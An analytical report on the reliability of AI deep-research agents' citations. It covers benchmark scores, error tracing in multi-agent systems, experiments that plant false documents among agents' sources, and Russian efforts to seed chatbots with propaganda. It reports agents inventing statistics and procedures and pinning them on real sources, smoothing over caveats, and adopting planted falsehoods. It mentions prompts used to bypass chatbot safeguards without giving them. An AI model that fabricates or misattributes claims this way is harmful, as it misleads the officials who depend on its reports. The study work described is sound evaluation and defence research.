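
| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
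| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link checks failed and 94 per cent of the pages were relevant, yet fewer than half of the claims passed Fact Check. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

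Onweller and colleagues report 130 questions, but each model may have answered fewer, because success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for only 17 per cent of its questions, so its results are based on very little text.

Fact Check is also strict in ways that probably lower the scores. It compares a claim with one citation at a time, so a claim that needs two sources fails against both. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that drew on other material. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. The paper gives no limit for the Fact Check judge, but with the same limit, that judge would have missed any support further down the page. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but did not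 publish a rate of agreement.

Older systems did better on other benchmarks. Li and colleagues collected reports in July 2025 and found that 79 per cent of cited statements from OpenAI's agent matched their sources, as did 73 per cent from Google's. Their checker compared each statement with the most relevant passage it found on the cited page, which makes a statement more likely to pass. Because the tests differ so much, any decline in citation accuracy must be smaller than the difference in scores.

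Li and colleagues also had models with web access check the uncited statements. The models judged 96 per cent of those from OpenAI's agent to be correct. They checked whether the statements were true, not whether a particular page supported them, so the result does not mean that uncited statements are safer than cited ones.

In Haque and colleagues' benchmark, the cited source supported 86 per cent of claims from OpenAI's agent, 76 per cent from Perplexity's, 70 per cent from Google's and 53 per cent from Grok. These reports followed the format of one investment research firm. With another firm's format, the rate for Google's agent dropped to 45 per cent, but the share of its claims that were missing from their sources also fell, from 17 to 12 per cent. The share with links that the checker could not use, because they were generic, changeable or inaccessible, rose from 13 to 43 per cent.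 A low support rate can therefore mean that many sources were impossible to check.

### Whether deeper searching helps

A deep research agent works by making tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine. Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching produces better-supported reports by running two models under seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The table gives the Fact Check scores in per cent.

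| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Between the lowest and highest limits, the score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop is 42 points, which the paper's abstract reports as 42 per cent. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92 per cent throughout. The researchers think a model confuses facts from different sources more often as the number of sources grows.

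The trend is the same for both models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 per cent in the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is better than its score at every limit above two in this experiment. The paper does not give the number of claims behind each score, so the last drop, from 37 to 17 per cent, could be partly due to chance.

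An agent limited to two calls also has few pages to write about, so it probably makes fewer and simpler claims. Suppose it makes ten claims, eight of them supported, while an agent with 150 calls makes 100 claims, 58 of them supported. The longer report has 50 more supported claims, but the reviewer has to find 42 unsupported ones instead of two. A short search on a narrow question is safer for an office with little time to check.

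### Where the errors enter

A deep research system often consists of several agents, each a model with its own instructions. A searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced errors in three open-source systems of this kind to the agent that introduced them.

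A judge model compared each sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it, not with the original web pages. It first collected every passage in that material that supported the sentence. If those passages did not fully support it, the error was called a hallucination, a term that here covers more than outright fabrication. The judge then removed passages that had no citation of their own. If the remaining passages were not enough to support the sentence, the agent had relied on uncited input. Finally, the judge examined the citations on the sentence itself. If there were none, the error was uncited output. If they left out a source that the sentence needed, the error was insufficient citations.

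When a sentence in a final report was faulty, Hirsch and colleagues repeated the test agent by agent, starting with the orchestrator and working backwards. They ran 20 questions through each system.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
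| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Low citation recall had different causes in the three systems. In AI-Q, most faulty sentences agreed with the notes, but the orchestrator had dropped or misplaced the citation. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so a polished report is poor evidence that the cited sources support its claims.

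The orchestrator's share of the errors is partly due to the method. The tracing works backwards and stops at the first fault, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, only the orchestrator's fault counts. In a separate sample of sentences from AI-Q's agents, 71 per cent of the researcher's sentences contained an error, compared with 31 per cent of the orchestrator's, though many of the researcher's sentences never reached a report.

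Agents that summarised one page at a time made the fewest errors. In these single-page summaries, 0.9 per cent of MS-Agent's sentences and 15 per cent of TrajectoryKit's were faulty. In AI-Q, a search service summarised several pages together, and 62 per cent of its sentences were faulty. Different models wrote these summaries, so the number of pages may not be the only cause.

One of AI-Q's reports concerned a new US Space Force office that coordinates activity between the Earth and the Moon. The search service's summary added that the office would share its tracking data with NASA and allies and put it in joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained these commitments. The researcher repeated the plan for the databases and linked to real articles about the office. The orchestrator kept the links and wrote that public reporting indicated such plans. Both agents had restated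 their input correctly, but a defence analyst who opened the articles would find no mention of the databases.

Rewriting can also hide a fabrication. In another report, the researcher made up a detailed procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands, and cited the real manual. The orchestrator reduced the procedure to a general remark about schedules, which a reader would be less likely to question.

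Hirsch and colleagues then tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. They told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and, separately, replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the pages. Each fix raised citation recall from 64.5 to about 70 per cent without lowering report quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so chance may explain part of the gain.

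The judge model's own mistakes affect all these figures. Human annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the method gave the same label for 76 per cent of them.

### Cyber threat reports

Even a model that has the right document in front of it can take the wrong fact from it. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral 350 real reports on hacking groups. The task was to extract the name of the group, the date its campaign began, the software flaws it exploited and its method of attack. The researchers measured precision, the share of extracted items that were correct:

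precision = correct items ÷ (correct items + wrong items)

The result was 0.76, so about one item in four was wrong. Earlier studies reported 0.83 to 0.89, but on texts of about 20 to 100 words, while these reports averaged 3,009 words. The earlier studies also used different data, so length may not explain the whole difference.

Mezzi and colleagues' explanation fits the way analysts write such reports. A report about one group often mentions other groups that used the same method, or earlier campaigns by the same group. One report on the group APT37 contained wording that pointed to both links in spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages aimed at chosen people) and an unknown method of attack. In context, the links were the right answer.

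A hasty support check can miss this kind of error. If a draft attributes an attack to a group that the cited report mentions only in passing, a reviewer who searches the page for the group's name will find it, so the reviewer also has to check whether the report connects the group with that attack. Hirsch and colleagues found low error rates for single-page summaries, but this does not rule out the problem, because they tested whether a sentence agreed with the page, not whether it stated the fact an analyst needed.

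### Questions about the news

For current affairs, the broadest evidence comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems, defined as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Overall, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue.

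Gemini raised the average considerably. The full report by the EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing issue in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25 per cent of each other assistant's. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the average for the other three was about 17 per cent. Some of the faulty answers attributed a wrong claim to a news organisation that never made it, which can damage the organisation's reputation.

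These are percentages of answers, whereas the benchmarks above assess individual claims. An answer with one bad attribution among ten counts as bad. If every answer contained ten claims and each failed independently, a failure rate of 3.6 per cent per claim would make 31 per cent of answers bad.

The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 per cent in the EBU study. The lower figure probably covers only the answers comparable with the BBC's earlier test, because the share across all the EBU's answers was 45 per cent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's page on the project, describes the EBU study as a second round and says the organisers were looking for ways to continue on a rolling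 basis.

### How often human authors misquote

Human authors also attach claims to sources that do not support them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical publications. A quotation here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. The review found that 16.9 per cent of the quotations were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0).

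Major errors, in which the source seriously conflicts with the claim or does not support it at all, made up 8.0 per cent of quotations. Minor errors made up 7.8 per cent. For example, one article mentioned 42 patients where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article instead of the study that produced the finding. The error rate had not improved since researchers began to measure it in the 1980s.

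The human rate also depends on the counting method. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4 per cent. Many of the underlying studies counted references, although authors often cite one reference several times. When Jergas and Baethge later estimated the number of quotations for those studies, the rate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0 per cent.

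The leading models in Onweller and colleagues' test had failure rates from 23 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) to 61 per cent (GPT-5 Mini), which look worse than the 17 per cent error rate for medical quotations. But human reviewers judged most of the medical quotations, under definitions that varied between studies, while a model judged the agents' claims and counted uncertain ones as failures. The human error rates also vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. The best models' failure rates fall within that range, but GPT-5 Mini's does not.

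The subject matter also differs. Most of the medical quotations come from peer-reviewed articles, and a threat assessment written to a deadline may contain more errors or fewer. The medical studies also did not count claims that needed a citation but had none, a common fault in the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined.

Haque and colleagues came closer to a comparison within one field by checking reports from the two investment firms whose formats the agents had followed. These reports, written by human analysts, had few citations, so a model searched the web for evidence on each claim. For one firm, the model confirmed 76 per cent of claims, could not verify 19 per cent and classed 5 per cent as errors, some of which came from rounding or conflicting evidence. For the other firm, the three published shares add up to only 56 per cent, so they are of little use. The test also measured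 whether claims were true rather than whether cited pages supported them, which is what the test of the agents measured. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and have reviewers check both sets of drafts against their citations without knowing which drafts came from models.

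## False sources repeated accurately

A support check can't catch a draft that accurately repeats a false source. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. Six presented the ban as fact, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). One cited three articles, all of which reported a ban and so supported its answer. But Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

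Publishers sometimes print false information by mistake, and sometimes they plant it. For example, in 2024 several chatbots repeated a claim by an invented Secret Service agent and cited FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org, which NewsGuard identified as part of a Russian disinformation network. A partisan outlet may print only true facts but leave out those that embarrass its sponsor. Pages also go out of date. If a web page correctly reported twelve Norland landing craft at Port Amsel in May, a September draft saying the craft "are" there matches the page but may still be wrong.

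A reviewer therefore has to judge the source's reliability separately, by asking how the publisher could know the fact and whether anyone else with direct knowledge agrees. This usually means looking beyond the cited page.

### False documents among an agent's sources

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often deep research agents accept a false source. For each of 100 research tasks, they prepared one false conclusion and checked it by hand against authoritative records. A model then wrote documents supporting these conclusions, in different formats and with different apparent publishers. The researchers added the documents to the material available to the agents and put nothing on the public web.

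A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it mentioned, quoted or refuted it. A model scored the reports, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators for 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows the results in per cent for runs with up to three false documents, all written like research papers from prestigious institutions.

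| System | Model | Reports adopting the false conclusion | Tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document | Adoption once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 76 | 94 | 80.9 |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 65 | 96 | 67.7 |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 | 97 | 61.9 |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 60 | 92 | 65.2 |
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 55 | 72 | 76.4 |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 50 | 98 | 51.0 |
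| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini | 54 | not given | not given |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the adoption rate. On Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker did better than DeerFlow mainly because its searches found the false documents less often. Once it found one, it adopted the conclusion almost as often as DeerFlow did.

Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusions. A single false document raised the average share of reports that did so to 54.7 per cent for the open-source systems, and adding more made little difference. The documents' appearance mattered more, as the average was 61 per cent for documents written as papers and 37.5 per cent for social media posts making the same claims. When the papers came from obscure publishers instead of prestigious ones, the average fell to 46 per cent, and Gemini's rate fell from 54 to 8 per cent.

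Timing had the largest effect. If the false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted their conclusion. If they appeared only in the last search before writing, 85.5 per cent did, probably because no later results could contradict or displace them.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as false. Three of those models also powered the open-source agents. A model could therefore identify a document as false when checking was its only task but still rely on it when writing a report.

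Instructing the agent in DeerFlow to verify important claims helped only partly, lowering adoption from 60–76 per cent to 37–57 per cent. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58 per cent. With both measures the range was 15–62 per cent, and on Intern-S1-Pro the combination did worse than either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same material, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

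Even explicitly telling a model to ignore a source does not always work. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 24 per cent of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 per cent by GPT-4o and 43 per cent by Llama 3.3 70B.

Zhu and colleagues' rates apply when an agent has access to a false document, and their experiment did not measure how often that happens on the open web. At least one of the false conclusions concerned a made-up feature of a chemistry program. Honest authors have no reason to write about a feature that doesn't exist, so an agent finds support for it and little to contradict it. Gemini received the documents as files instead of search results, which is closer to an official uploading papers for a report to Congress than to an agent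 browsing the web.

### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. Few people read the sites, and one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the operators mainly want to reach AI models by flooding training data and search results with their stories. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

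In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) found a rate of only 5 per cent.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or run | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Choice of questions | 15 false claims spread by the network | 5 questions from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure details from Pravda stories |
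| Wording | Each claim put neutrally, as if true, and with intent to produce misinformation | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The shares of answers with Pravda links are fairly close, so differences in question wording and scoring probably explain much of the gap in repetition. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a "malign actor", and some of these included instructions for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three kinds of wording. The 151 answers that repeated a false claim barely outnumber the 150 malign prompts, so the rate for neutral questions may have been far below a third. Still, when asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the invented story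 as fact.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not release all its prompts and that it confused claims a chatbot repeated with claims the chatbot flagged as disinformation. The second objection is only partly supported by NewsGuard's scoring rules. An answer that labelled the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, but one that repeated the claim with only a caveat counted as a failure.

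The Harvard study also has weaknesses. Its 416 answers come from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they reveal little about other topics. NewsGuard had published the five borrowed claims six weeks earlier, giving the companies time to correct their chatbots' answers.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics that credible sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever else exists. All 34 links came from the narrower questions rather than the three widely debunked claims, and Copilot gave 28 of them.

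NewsGuard's own editor for AI and foreign influence largely accepts this mechanism. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) describes a Russian story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's defence command denied having an instructor of that name. There was almost no information online about the name before the story appeared, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

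The remaining disagreement is over whether the operators intend to fill data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt it, because the sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But bulk publication can fill a void unintentionally, and researchers cannot infer the operators' intent from chatbot answers. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated Russian falsehoods from other outlets, so blocking one network is not enough. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here because it sells AI developers a service that tracks false claims and the sites spreading them.

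The data-void explanation is less reassuring for analysts than for the public. Alyukov and colleagues expect few ordinary users to ask such narrow questions, but analysts routinely ask about a particular officer, unit or laboratory.

### Results from 2026

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots about 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each narrative once neutrally and once as if it were true, without any malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and some of the remaining answers were muddled but partly right. Ordinary search engines were more likely than the chatbots to offer nothing that challenged the false story. NPR also cites a working paper co-written by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more errors where questionable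 sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, a result that fits the data-void account.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Part of that rise may reflect fewer refusals, because by 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In January, the rate for 11 chatbots was more than 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims tested change from one audit to the next, so the figures do not show a clear trend.

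The language of a prompt can also affect how often a chatbot repeats falsehoods. Lin and Blachez found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026) that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. An analyst who asks in the local language to get closer to events may therefore get worse sources.

The results of studies that count partisan citations depend heavily on who decides which outlets are partisan. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 per cent of answers about three conflicts. FDD's experts included Qatar's Al Jazeera in their list of state-aligned outlets, and that outlet alone appeared in answers to 52 per cent of questions. FDD plausibly explains that such outlets appear so often because they are free to read, while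 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles.

The user's wording also affects which sources appear. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions demanding evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in 300 answers led to the Pravda network.

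### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, several outlets repeat one claim, which then looks independently confirmed. For example, suppose a draft states that the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and cites NewsGuard's report, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper whose authors filtered propaganda out of a model's training data. All three give the figure, so all three citations pass a support check.

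| Citation in the draft | Where its authors got the figure |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | The American Sunlight Project |
| Alliance for Securing Democracy | NewsGuard |
| *TildeOpen LLM* | The American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard |

The draft's three citations all trace back to one estimate by the American Sunlight Project. According to NewsGuard, the project extrapolated from a sample in which the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours. That rate gives 3.7 million a year, slightly above the project's figure of "approximately 3.6 million", and the project thought its estimate was low because the sample omitted some of the busiest sites. Others then repeated this estimated yearly rate as a count for 2024. In its opening paragraph, NewsGuard describes the 3.6 million articles as "incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, although the chatbots in its audit cited 92 of them.

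Counting copies of a report as confirmation can make a "likely" claim look "almost certain". Suppose a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent, which is "likely" on the American scale. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), a probability of 96 per cent, which is "almost certain". If two of the three sources copied the other, the probability should stay at 75 per cent.

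Corroboration needs a separate measurement. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* provides one. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company Check First gathered data from the network and found more than 3.7 million articles. This count supports the size of the estimate, but it confirms the yearly rate only if the data covers about a year.

A false conclusion may also mislead a model more often when several documents repeat it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, all the false documents for a task gave the same conclusion, and Gemini adopted it in 27 per cent of reports when it had one such document and 54 per cent when it had three. Gemini may have treated the repetition as confirmation, or it may simply have been more likely to use at least one of the documents.

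A model can also invent the false claim that a source repeats and a later draft cites. For instance, once a police report had cited an invented match, a later draft could cite the police report accurately. Sadeghi notes that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbot answers to support their own stories. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that, in experiments with recirculated machine text, complete false claims appeared more often even as explicit endorsement became rarer. A draft can thus repeat a false claim without endorsing it, as something that "some reports suggest".

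### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services in many NATO countries grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information, a system often called the Admiralty code.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
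| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

In the Admiralty grading system, the letter depends on the source's record and its access to the facts, and the number depends on how well the information fits with what other sources report. A usually reliable source can pass on something doubtful (B4), and an unreliable one can report something that others confirm (E1). A source with no known record gets an F, though it may turn out to be excellent. A 1 requires independent confirmation, so circular reporting can turn a 3 into a false 1 without affecting the letter.

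*SWARM* (2026) shows that grading only the source can miss many documents that support propaganda. Annotators checked whether 2,183 documents from search results supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed 251 supporting documents, 69 per cent of which were on the sites of mainstream media, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. The list had an F1 score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that supported a narrative) with recall (the share of supporting documents that were flagged). GPT-5-nano, which read the text, had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.76, for an F1 of about 0.70. Many of its false alarms were documents that discussed a narrative's topic factually.

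A model reading a web page gets the text and usually a date and a publisher's name. The page does not show how often the publisher's earlier reports proved right, or, in many cases, how the author learned the facts. A model may know a famous outlet's reputation from training, but this knowledge is patchy. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, it missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that was not on the list. Axios reported that chatbots have also mistaken Russian lookalike sites for established publications. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, so the web address did not reveal the article's origin.

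Models sometimes trace a claim well. In NPR's test, ChatGPT pointed out that the signature count for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Identifying a shared origin in this way helps with the number in the grade. The letter still requires a record of the source's past reports, which an office would have to keep and give to the model. For a website that nobody in the office has used before, the correct letter is usually F.

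## Judgements stated too strongly or without alternatives

A draft can reach a conclusion that its sources do not justify, even when the sources are all real and reliable and the draft reports each one correctly. Reviewers can look for four faults of this kind: claim smoothing (the loss of a source's qualifications), likelihood words without a basis, assumptions presented as findings, and missing alternatives. A likelihood word lacks a basis when the draft does not explain why the author chose it over a stronger or weaker one. The examples below are invented and again concern Norland.

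| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim smoothing | Norland's navy can land troops on schedule. | In the one exercise that the study covered, held in calm weather, Norland's navy landed troops on schedule. |
| Likelihood word without a basis | Norland is very likely to hold a landing exercise by the end of June. | Norland is likely to hold a landing exercise by the end of June, as it did in seven of the past ten years. |
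| Assumption presented as a finding | The twelve craft at Port Amsel show that Norland is preparing an exercise. | Images show twelve craft at Port Amsel. This assessment assumes that Norland gathers craft there only for exercises. If it also gathers them for repairs, the images are weak evidence of an exercise. |
| Missing alternative | Norland gathered the craft for an exercise. | Norland probably gathered the craft for an exercise. Yearly repairs would also explain them, but the images show no work in the dockyard. |

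A reviewer can fix the assumption by rewriting the sentence. The other three fixes require facts missing from the draft, such as how often Norland held the exercise in past years, so someone has to go back to the sources.

### Measuring claim smoothing

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often research agents smooth their conclusions. The paper defines a smoothed claim as a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, that as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. An ordinary check of whether the citations support the claim can miss this, because every citation may support it while other passages in the same documents limit it.

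A model first extracted each report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. The model then grouped the evidence by topic. Finally, another model, GPT-5, determined how much the conclusion would have to change to fit the evidence.

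| Score | Smallest change that would make the claim fit the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

One claim that scored 4 came from a report by Google's Gemini Deep Research on fake GPS signals that mislead connected vehicles. According to the report, combining satellite positions with motion sensors and laser mapping protects a vehicle even against a perfect imitation of a satellite's signal. The cited evidence showed that this combination often detects or limits such attacks, but also showed failures and delays, so an official who relied on the report would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

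Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 claims on four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
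| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

The two OpenAI models also had the lowest mean scores on the other three sets, and Gemini had the highest. Favouritism could explain this, since the judge, GPT-5, is also an OpenAI model. A check on 73 claims from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini makes that less likely. A human reader who did not know which system had written each claim ranked the three in the same order as GPT-5, and so did judges from Google and Anthropic. But the model judges exaggerated the differences. The gap between Luna and Gemini was 0.75 points for the human reader, 1.33 for GPT-5 and about 1.5 for the other two judges.

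GPT-5 also flagged too many claims by the human reader's standard. Of the claims it scored 3 or higher, the reader scored only 62 per cent that high. But scoring is partly subjective, and two human readers gave the same score to just 58 per cent of claims. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Neither comes from intelligence work, where the evidence is often thinner and more contradictory than in published research.

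### Full documents and specific instructions

The qualifications missing from a smoothed claim are often deep inside a document, and Luna and Sonnet 5 seldom opened the documents they cited. Luna opened 19 per cent of them and otherwise worked from search extracts, typically of about 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, although Anthropic's search tool does not show how much text it passes to the model. QUEST visited 74 per cent, but a second model read the pages for it and returned only extracts relevant to its search.

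Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again under different conditions. In some runs, the models received the full text of the documents they had cited. In some runs, they received instructions to state the conditions under which a result was shown, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language that the sources do not clearly warrant. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

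| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither measure alone reduced the rate much for Luna, but together they more than halved it for both models. The reports written with both measures were 30 to 40 per cent longer than the originals, so they had not become emptier.

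When Luna had only search extracts, it wrote that an AI model called LIMO performed better than a rival called s1. When it had the full papers, it wrote that LIMO's reported scores were higher, but that the two studies had evaluated their models differently, so the scores did not prove that LIMO was better. An analyst who compares two navies using each navy's own exercise reports faces the same problem.

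Officials who upload all the papers for a report to Congress have already done half of what worked, provided that the software gives the model whole files rather than excerpts. They would still have to add the instructions, and even with both, a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions were still materially overstated.

A list of the evidence for and against each conclusion may be nearly as useful for revising a report as the full documents. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only these lists, which were about a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents. Graded on expert-written criteria, the reports improved at least as much as when the models had the full documents. This test measured the reports' general quality and did not score smoothing again.

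### Overgeneralised summaries

A model can broaden a claim even when summarising a single short text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 medical articles they summarised. The study looked for three changes: dropping the number or group to which a result applied, moving a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. If a study found that sanctions on one bank reduced a country's arms imports in 2019, the summary "Sanctions reduce arms imports" would make the first two changes, and "The government should impose sanctions" would add the third.

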